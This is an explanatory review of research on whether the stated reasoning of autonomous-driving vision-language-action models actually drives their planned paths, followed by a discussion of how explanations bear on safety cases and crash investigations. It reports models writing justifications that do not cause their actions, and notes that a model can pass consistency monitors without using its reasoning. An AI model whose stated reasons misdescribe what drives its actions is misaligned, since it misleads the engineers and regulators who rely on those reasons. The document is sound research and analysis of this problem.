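An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition for driving. In their version, the reasoning goes from a description of the scene to a justification and then to a manoeuvre $z_K$, such as "turn right". If researchers overwrite the manoeuvre with another one, $z'$, the path may depend only on the new one:

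$$p\big(a\mid do(z_K=z'),\,x\big)=p(a\mid z').$$

Here $do$ means that the researchers set the manoeuvre themselves. If they change "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model turns right, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the images alone.

No good driver could fully meet this standard, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is. The model has to get such details from the images when it plans the path. A more realistic requirement is that the reasoning determines the decision, while the images determine how the car carries it out.

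Researchers first developed these tests for language models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting errors, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the reasoning. Checking accuracy can't replace this test, since *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for general reasoning models, found that accuracy was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

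### Replacing the reasoning

For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, researchers at the Korean university KAIST edited the reasoning of four models on recorded drives. They used 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. Any new wording can move a path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

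$$\Delta=d(\text{edited text})-d(\text{paraphrase}),$$

where $d$ is the average distance in metres between the new path and the one the model planned from its own text. For comparison, they blanked the cameras.

| Change | AutoVLA (799 scenes) | ORION (799) | AutoVLA (349) | Alpamayo-R1 (349) | Alpamayo-1.5 (349) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
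| Rewrite the decision | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Use another scene's decision | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes to the stated decision, and these moved its path only 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its sentence had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 can therefore plan nearly the same path without a sentence, but a false sentence can change that path.

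In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in the Carla simulator and found a much stronger influence. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. They then had Alpamayo-1.5 drive along an empty road and kept replacing its reasoning with a false statement about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual (95 per cent confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). With a false statement about a pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less.

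ORION reacted to the words but hardly to their meaning. A text that told it to accelerate made it brake more. The researchers also inserted a text that ORION had written while braking, and this shortened the planned path in 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it in 81 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating only the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. *ORION* (2025) had stated that the model's path follows its reasoning and that examples of this demonstrated "the surprising interpretability of our method", but those examples can't establish that the path depends on what the reasoning means.

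*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested replaced reasoning in only one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers inserted five contradictory texts, including one about a red light and others that called for a left or right turn. With the camera images available, none noticeably changed the path of Alpamayo-1.5 or the other three models tested. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to follow the texts when the researchers hid the images, and followed them more closely when they also hid the car's past motion. The two general-purpose models produced degenerate paths without images.

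### Why the results for Alpamayo differ

The effects that the KAIST researchers and Nguyen and colleagues measured on Alpamayo-1.5 are closer in size than they look. In a single planning step, Nguyen and colleagues' false statement about a car shortened the path by 0.39 metres over the first two seconds. Steady braking of that strength would shorten it by about 4 metres over the full 6.4 seconds, compared with the 1.6 to 2.1 metres by which the KAIST edits moved the end of the path. The 20-metre difference built up because the simulated car received the false statement repeatedly as it drove.

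Carla may account for the rest. Its images look different from the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, so the model may rely less on the images and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as an upper limit. Their road was also empty, whereas a false sentence about a recorded scene often contradicts something clearly visible. A weak response to the text in such scenes may be good driving, since a careful driver should ignore a passenger who calls the road clear when a pedestrian is standing on it. When Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the simulated road and told the model that the road was clear, the text's influence depended on how visible the obstacle was.

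The result from *CausalDriveBench* is harder to reconcile with the others. The inserted text did not affect Alpamayo-1.5's path even when the researchers hid both the images and the past motion, which left little else for the path to depend on. The text may not have reached the action expert. The experiment used only one scene, so it should count for much less than the other two.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* uses far more data, with 7,285 questions about 850 scenes, such as whether a parked car affects what the driver does. Across 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was only −0.1. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A correlation across models also can't establish whether any one model uses its reasoning to plan.

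None of these experiments covers Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's newer and larger model.

### Changing what the cameras show

The KAIST researchers also edited the images to erase the object that each model gave as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models' new reasoning consistently left out the erased object, so the objects named in the reasoning do depend on the images.

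The path didn't always change when the stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the truck was edited out, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. This matches the last row of the first table, where the model chooses a path for some other reason and then justifies it. But the speed and past motion given to the model weren't edited, and they may have kept the path from changing much.

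Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini to paint hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes, and to assess how well the models responded. Their own planner, trained to give consistent reasons, appropriately changed its path in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12. It did both, with the reasoning matching the manoeuvre, in 5. If the two responses were unrelated, they would be expected to coincide in about 4 scenes.

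They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, which succeeded in about 3 scenes. A difference of two scenes is too small to support that claim. The low totals for both models are more informative, although neither had trained on AI-generated images.

### When the words match the path

A simpler test is to compare the stated reason with the planned path, but both a match and a mismatch can mislead. When AutoVLA's reasoning mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet changing the decision in its text had little effect on the path. One likely explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a route instruction. An instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, without the word influencing the path.

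Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side the model had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. The KAIST researchers take this as evidence that the model's words don't describe its driving. But many of those statements are about nudges, which NVIDIA defines as brief or temporary shifts to get round something. By the end of the six-second path, the car may be back in the middle of its lane, or a bend may have carried it the other way. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a fairer test.

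In the CARLA simulator, ORION's actions matched its words well, even though the meaning of the words had little influence on the actions. Alpamayo-1.5 often scored lower on this match because it slowed down early and its text kept saying to slow down when the car was barely moving.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines whether a car could check that its stated reasoning matches its path as it drives. This is difficult partly because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check whether the car is yielding to a cyclist, a monitor has to detect the cyclist, so it can fail in the same way as other run-time checks. A mismatch would still be a useful warning, but a match is much weaker evidence because the model could have produced both the reasoning and the path from the same mistake.

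### Reasons written with the outcome in view

Part of the problem may come from how developers make the training data. They often show a large AI model, the teacher, a recorded scene and the path the car later took, and have it write the reasoning for that path. The teacher then only has to justify a known outcome, so a driving model trained on these texts learns to write justifications.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns. The same teacher wrote two explanations for each scene from identical images and instructions, except that one prompt also contained ten points of the car's future path. Two people then rated all 200 explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

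| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hallucinations | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 60.5% | 24% |

The raters called the remaining 15.5 per cent of comparisons a tie. A severe hallucination is an invented object, event or traffic control that matters for the decision. In one case, the teacher's explanation for a turn cited a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there. The researchers chose difficult scenes, so the error rates in ordinary driving are probably lower. But even when the teacher wasn't shown the future path, more than a quarter of its explanations contained a severe hallucination, so hiding the path only partly solves the problem.

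In NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, annotators mark the moment of decision in each clip and may name only causes that were visible before it. This stops them from explaining a lane change by something that happened two seconds later. But they still start from the decision the recorded car made and look for factors that fit it, so they could pick a visible pedestrian when the driver had slowed down for a pothole.

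Labels that reflect the outcome may also make the predicted path depend more on the sentence. They contain information about what the driver did next that the images lack, so using the sentence helps the network predict the path during training. But the same labels could make the model's stated reasons less accurate.

### Training the path to follow the reasoning

Developers can reward a model for planning a path that fits its reasoning, as NVIDIA does. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA found that rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made Alpamayo's paths worse, and added this reward for consistency to prevent that. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to replaced reasoning three to five times as strongly as the released version of Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger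 language model and more training data. However, *RFEval* found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful in general-purpose models.

The consistency reward may have made Alpamayo-1.5 worse at answering questions about driving. It scored 36.9 per cent on *CausalDriveBench*, where random guessing would score about 46 per cent and the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored 70.6 per cent. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward taught the model to stick to explanations that suit ordinary driving. OpenREAD, which was trained with separate rewards for correct answers and good paths, lost only 2.3 points compared with its own base model. Their explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on three models that differ in many other ways.

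Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links in the chain from the images through the reasoning steps to the path. They then rewarded a planner for passing these checks. On about 20,000 German scenes, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of this planner's outputs, compared with 43.4 per cent for a planner rewarded mainly for accurate paths. The first planner's average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The researchers also point out that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the reasoning.

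Huang and colleagues changed the order of events. Their model first reasons about the scene and commits to a decision, and only then receives a set of candidate paths to choose from. The reward is a product,

$$R=R_{\text{choice}}\times R_{\text{reasoning}},$$

where the first factor is 1 for picking the candidate closest to the recorded path and 0 otherwise, and the second is the weighted share of scene-specific criteria that the reasoning meets. A good explanation of a wrong choice therefore earns nothing.

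One model's accuracy on 500 difficult scenes rose from 28.1 to 56.6 per cent before any training when the researchers showed it the candidates later. Training with the full reward raised accuracy to 77.9 per cent, and rewarding only the choice still raised it to 76.4. Adding the reasoning criteria made the model's reasons much better, raising its causal reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.66, but did not clearly improve its choices, because the 1.5-point gain in accuracy is within the range of chance.

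### Better driving and correct diagnosis

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its path. Reasoning can have either property without the other. On 200 samples, they compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning had not improved or had got worse. A developer who only wants fewer crashes could accept this, but an engineer investigating a crash needs to know whether the stated reason affected the model's choice of path.

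She can test this by correcting the sentence, as she would correct a faulty object list. Suppose the car didn't brake for a cyclist that its reasoning didn't mention. If it still doesn't brake when the sentence mentions the cyclist, the missing words can't be the whole explanation. If it does brake, the missing words still may not have caused the crash, because one failure to detect the cyclist could have kept the cyclist out of both the sentence and the path. (In a car that chooses between this model's path and a conventional system's, she must first check which one it followed.)

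One of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments comes close to such a diagnosis. On an empty suburban road in Carla, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four runs, and its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. The invented obstacles probably stopped the car, but a strong enough instruction might have overridden some other cause. To rule that out, the researchers could have removed only the speed bumps and animals from the reasoning, without adding an instruction.

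## How explanation could strengthen a safety argument

If engineers find out what a driving decision depends on, and confirm it by changing the cause and seeing the decision change, they can use that explanation to repair the model. It has a narrower role in a safety case, which is the manufacturer's argument that the car is safe enough. Every guarantee rests on assumptions, such as that the tested crossings are a fair sample of real ones. An explanation strengthens the guarantee only if it gives good grounds for believing one of those assumptions.

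### From 95 trillion tests to 625

A tester who describes the approach to a pedestrian crossing with 20 parameters of five values each has about 95 trillion cases to run. Suppose engineers conclude that whether the car brakes depends on only four of the parameters: its speed, its distance from the crossing, the pedestrian's distance from the kerb, and the contrast between her clothes and the background. The tester then needs only

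$$5^4=625$$

tests, one for each combination of the four. Each test stands for $5^{16}$, or about 153 billion, cases that differ only in things that don't affect the decision.

If the explanation is right, passing 625 tests rules out every failure. Without the explanation, passing 625 randomly chosen tests would let the tester claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, which could still mean more than 450 billion failures.

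The explanation has to be right about the whole scenario. An attribution map of one frame may show that rain didn't matter in that frame, but the tester needs to know that no combination of the other 16 parameters ever changes the decision. Several influences that look negligible when measured one at a time may together make the network miss the pedestrian.

### Why more tests don't remove the doubt

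Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how doubt about an assumption limits confidence in a claim. Let $G$ be the claim, $E$ the passed tests and $A$ the assumption. If $\alpha$ is the doubt that the tests would leave if the assumption were certainly true, then

$$P(\text{not }G\mid E)\;\le\;\alpha\,P(A)+P(\text{not }A).$$

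The formula takes the worst case, in which the claim is false whenever the assumption is false. In their example, if a protection system handles 4,603 demands without failing, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the tests resemble real use, the doubt about the failure rate rises from 1 to about 2 per cent.

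At the crossing, the 625 tests cover every case that the explanation distinguishes, so $\alpha$ is zero. If the explanation has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the doubt is 5 per cent, and this argument alone supports at most 95 per cent confidence, however many tests the car passes.

Testers can check the explanation without running extra tests by choosing the other 16 values at random in each test. If the explanation misses failures in 1 per cent of cases, 625 such tests have a 99.8 per cent chance of revealing at least one. If it misses failures in one case in a million, the chance is only 0.06 per cent. The tests can therefore expose a badly wrong explanation quickly, but a guarantee about deaths also has to rule out slightly wrong ones.

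An explanation can also reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate. If the test roads were certain to represent the roads where the fleet will drive, the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death, by the same formula. If there is a 4 per cent chance that they don't, it needs about 420 million, and if the chance is 5 per cent, no distance is enough. If engineers could show that the model relies on nothing peculiar to the test roads, and so reduce the chance from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, the fleet would need about 295 million miles.

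### Adding a second argument

A manufacturer can get past the 95 per cent limit with a second argument that doesn't rely on the explanation. Suppose a random sample of ordinary drives gives 90 per cent confidence in the same claim. If the two arguments go wrong independently, the claim is in doubt only when both do, so the doubts multiply:

$$0.05\times0.10=0.005,$$

which gives 99.5 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the same percentages for a program that engineers check by testing and by analysing its code. They also show how much depends on independence. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the two arguments are diverse and independent enough, their method multiplies 99.5 by 0.9 and reports 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent from the better argument alone, so it is best read as a warning.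 For arguments that largely overlap, they recommend simply taking the higher of the two figures.

Arguments from explanation and from testing can easily share a weakness. If engineers use the same simulator to derive the explanation and run the tests, unrealistic pedestrians in it can cause errors in both. A shared definition of failure causes the same problem. If "safe" means that the car touches nothing, a robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane and causes a crash behind it counts as safe in both arguments.

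Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much confidence a second argument adds when both arguments are based on testing. Each argument has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption, and the tests leave 10 per cent doubt even if the assumption is true. One argument alone gives 81 per cent confidence. Adding the second raises this to 89.1 per cent if there is a 1 per cent chance that both assumptions are false, and to 85.5 per cent if that chance is 5 per cent. The second argument adds nothing if the assumptions are always false together.

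Additional favourable evidence can even lower confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a program that engineers both test and verify against a written specification. In one case, testing and verification each left 12 per cent doubt on their own, and together they left 4.5 per cent. In another, 10,006 tests without a failure gave 99.96 per cent confidence, and a successful verification then reduced it to 96.7 per cent. In this model, a program could pass verification more easily if the specification was wrong, so passing made a wrong specification more likely. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers behind this case look unrealistic, but the reasoning also applies to explanations. Guided backpropagation draws tidy maps even for networks with random weights, so a tidy map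 from it is a reason to doubt the method and adds little support to the claim that the car is safe.

An assessor can also treat an explanation as evidence that she has before road testing begins. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, start with a prior confidence $\theta$ that the car has already reached a very low death rate $\varepsilon$, and otherwise assume the worst. To reach confidence $c$ that the rate is below $p$, the fleet needs approximately

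$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

miles without a death. They set $p$ at the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ at a hundredth of it. For 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure needs 69 million miles, and one who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. The formula gives 273 million for 50 per cent and 194 million for 70 per cent, so an explanation that moved an assessor from 50 to 70 per cent would save almost 80 million miles.

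No current explanation seems able to justify such a move. Knowing that a feature inside the network correlates weakly with braking gives little reason to believe that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues expect prior confidence to come from simulation, or from verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning.

Some engineers object to putting numbers on such judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. The 5 per cent doubt about the crossing explanation is also a judgement, but a manufacturer that writes it down at least gives others a figure to dispute.

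### Sorting and fixing failures

Explanations may be more useful for fixing known failures than for proving that no failures remain. Suppose a fleet logs 100 cases of needless braking, for mailboxes, bins, parking meters and a cardboard figure outside a shop. Engineers might sort these by appearance into 40 types. They then edit the images and find that in 70 cases the network mistakes narrow upright objects at the kerb for children. One fix might deal with all 70. This matters for Koopman's argument about rare surprises, because progress against them depends on how many related types each fix handles.

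The closest evidence from driving comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested a method that removes objects from a planner's input, mostly on artificial scenes. The method identifies which object matters but not why, so engineers would still have to work out that the mailbox and the bin belong together.

Once engineers suspect that failures share a cause, they can choose tests that would expose it, such as a row of unfamiliar posts. Neuron coverage, an early method for choosing tests by looking inside the network, gave mixed results. A suspected cause should be a better guide, because engineers can use it to predict which tests will fail. The driving studies that used sparse autoencoders to look for such causes inside the network didn't test whether it is a better guide.

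After a fix, the engineers need to know whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. Suppose the retrained car no longer brakes in any of the 70 cases. It may have learned to tell posts from children, memorised those particular posts, or started ignoring every narrow upright object, including children. In all three situations it would pass the old cases. The engineers could detect memorisation by testing the car on new posts, and could find out whether it ignores children by testing it on scenes with children standing beside posts.

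Fine-tuning can cause new failures. Bulat and colleagues' warehouse robot began to hit obstacles after it was fine-tuned. Ordinary tests revealed the problem without an explanation of it, so a company should run such tests whether or not it believes it has found the cause.

Showing that a fix did no harm could also reduce the test miles needed, but only if the evidence is nearly conclusive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an old software version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If this is only 99 per cent certain, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death, which would take well over a month at Waymo's pace in late 2025.

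### Limiting where the car drives, and warning it

An explanation could also identify roads that a company should exclude from the operational design domain. NVIDIA's saliency maps of its steering network PilotNet highlighted parked cars on a road without lane lines. If the network needs either lane lines or parked cars, the company could keep it off roads that have neither. The maps are only indirect evidence for this limit, so the company would still have to test the network on such roads to see whether it fails there. The car would also have to recognise such a road before entering it.

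The evidence for run-time warnings is better, though it comes from recordings. Yang and colleagues' risk score, based on attribution maps, ranked a plan with a predicted collision above one without 77 per cent of the time. Their maps take too long to compute in a moving car, but a faster method that did equally well might catch 30 per cent of dangerous plans while flagging 5 per cent of safe ones. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, the car would get about 1,700 false alarms for every real one. At ten plans a second, that is a false alarm about every two seconds. The car couldn't brake for each of them, but a company could use the score to decide which recordings to store for engineers.

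### Two reviews of explanation and safety

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field and sorts the field's contributions into five groups. Interpretable design means building the driving model so that people can follow it. Interpretable surrogates are simpler models that imitate it. Interpretable monitoring checks the model as it drives. Auxiliary explanations add outputs such as maps or sentences. Interpretable validation makes the testing easier to understand.

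These groups leave very different amounts of doubt in a safety argument. If all the information the planner uses passes through a readable list of objects, the list is part of the computation, and an engineer can correct it and see the effect. A surrogate's usefulness is limited by its measured error, which QuantiVA, for example, has to subtract from every predicted distance. An auxiliary sentence may have had no influence on the path.

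Kuznietsov and colleagues also propose SafeX, a modular framework that would combine methods from the review to explain the car's behaviour to users and ensure that its AI is safe. SafeX is a conceptual design, so its effect on crashes hasn't been measured. They call explanation necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI, and argue that cars can't fully rely on black boxes because nobody can yet certify these as safe. That argument no longer describes the law well, because the Dutch authority has since approved Tesla's system for supervised use, and the five main duties in the UN's new rules for driverless cars don't include explaining the model.

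Atakishiyev and colleagues ask more directly how explanations affect the safety of end-to-end driving. They present three analytical case studies in which explanations given during or after the drive could make it safer, and add lessons from two empirical studies. The analytical case studies can show how a benefit might arise, but not how often it would. Explanations during the drive also have to be very short because, as Atakishiyev and colleagues note, a driver usually has only a few seconds to take over. At 25 m/s, a car travels 50 metres while its driver reads for two seconds.

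Their table of visual explanation methods lists no driving study for "model translation", which would transfer everything a network has learned into a more interpretable model. A complete translation would help a safety case more than any visual explanation map, because engineers could analyse the interpretable model and install it in the car in place of the network.

### Two Tesla crashes

Crash investigators often do not need an explanation of the network. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight on where its road ended at a junction and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). He had engaged it, but data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report,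 *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

An attribution map or a stated reason from the network would have added almost nothing to the pedal record, because the network wasn't controlling the speed. The pedal record can't show why the driver pressed so hard, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But the record gives investigators reason to examine the driver and the pedal.

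On 22 August, a Tesla Model Y crossed the grass median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and slid into oncoming traffic, killing the driver of an SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to the regulator NHTSA lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). That doesn't establish that the software steered the car off the road, because manufacturers have to report serious crashes if such a system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The driver could have overridden it in that time, as in Katy.

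The public can't tell which happened, because Tesla redacted its report. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an ongoing investigation openly hostile to Tesla's secrecy, finds that the company withholds the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance crash reports. In virtually all of them, it also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the approved operating area. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Yet Tesla's head of AI quickly published the pedal data from the Katy crash, three days after it happened, according to Campbell.

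Tesla has been more open about its driverless cars. In May 2026 it released the narratives of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, and most were not the software's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Separately, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that the agency was auditing numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

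In the Vineland case, investigators would first need the records of the pedals, the steering wheel and the planned path. If the planned path stayed in the lane while the car left it, they should examine the driver, the controller and the tyres. If the planned path crossed the median, the fault lies in the driving software. Why the network chose that path matters only in this second case, and finding out would require the camera recordings and the exact software version, so that investigators could rerun the scene with changes. Better explanation methods can't help outsiders who have none of this material.

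### Whether regulators should require interpretable models

Supporters of a requirement can cite the formula for doubt, because a company that explains a finished network has to estimate how likely the explanation is to be wrong, while a model built around readable steps leaves much less to estimate. With such a model, investigators could also replace a faulty object list with the true one and test whether this prevents the crash. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end networks on similar grounds.

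A rule that required only readable outputs would achieve little. In one model that Li and colleagues built, removing the obstacle list hardly changed the driving score, because the planner got its information elsewhere. The regulator would have to require that the planner depend on the readable outputs, and test this by changing them. But that dependence would bring back the weakness of modular systems, in which the car can't slow for a ball that isn't on the list. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that the industry generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability, while Kuznietsov and colleagues mention the view that there may be no such trade-off. If there is a trade-off, and interpretable cars had 120 injury crashes where opaque ones had 100, the requirement would have to prevent 20 crashes through better diagnosis to match the opaque cars' safety.

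Opponents reply that measured performance is enough. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, and counting those crashes doesn't require explaining the network. The count also includes failures from causes no engineer has thought of. Explanations can reassure people without good reason. When Adebayo and colleagues showed people maps of the pixels that influenced faulty image classifiers, many still didn't reject the classifiers.

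But the count covers only past software on the roads where it drove. A company that uses those miles as evidence for next month's version, or for a new city, has to assume that the differences don't matter. An explanation is an attempt to test that assumption, which the company would otherwise often have to accept untested. Even Waymo has not driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths without such assumptions.

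A third group would use explanations in engineering work but keep them out of the safety case. An engineer who follows a wrong explanation loses an afternoon, because the next test fails and she tries something else. In a safety case, a wrong explanation may go unnoticed until someone is hurt, because it is used there to justify leaving tests out. This is the most persuasive of the three positions as long as explanation methods still give conflicting results about what a network uses.

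Developers can measure how often an explanation method is wrong. They could train networks with planted causes of behaviour, such as a sticker that makes the car brake, and ask a team that doesn't know the causes to find them using the method. If the team found the right cause in all of 59 randomly chosen networks, the developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the method errs in fewer than 5 per cent of such cases. Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones, so this figure might understate the error rate for a real car. The test would still provide better evidence than an expert's impression, which safety cases already accept.

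Even now, a safety case should include any explanation that counts against the car. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an approach to building safety cases, calls for a record of each reason to doubt a claim and how the developers dealt with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests looking for such reasons by building a counter case that tries to refute the claim. Explanation methods suit this work well because refuting a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. For example, an explanation must hold in every situation to support the claim that a car brakes only for real hazards, but engineers can refute that claim with a single mailbox that makes the car brake, a finding they can confirm on a test track.
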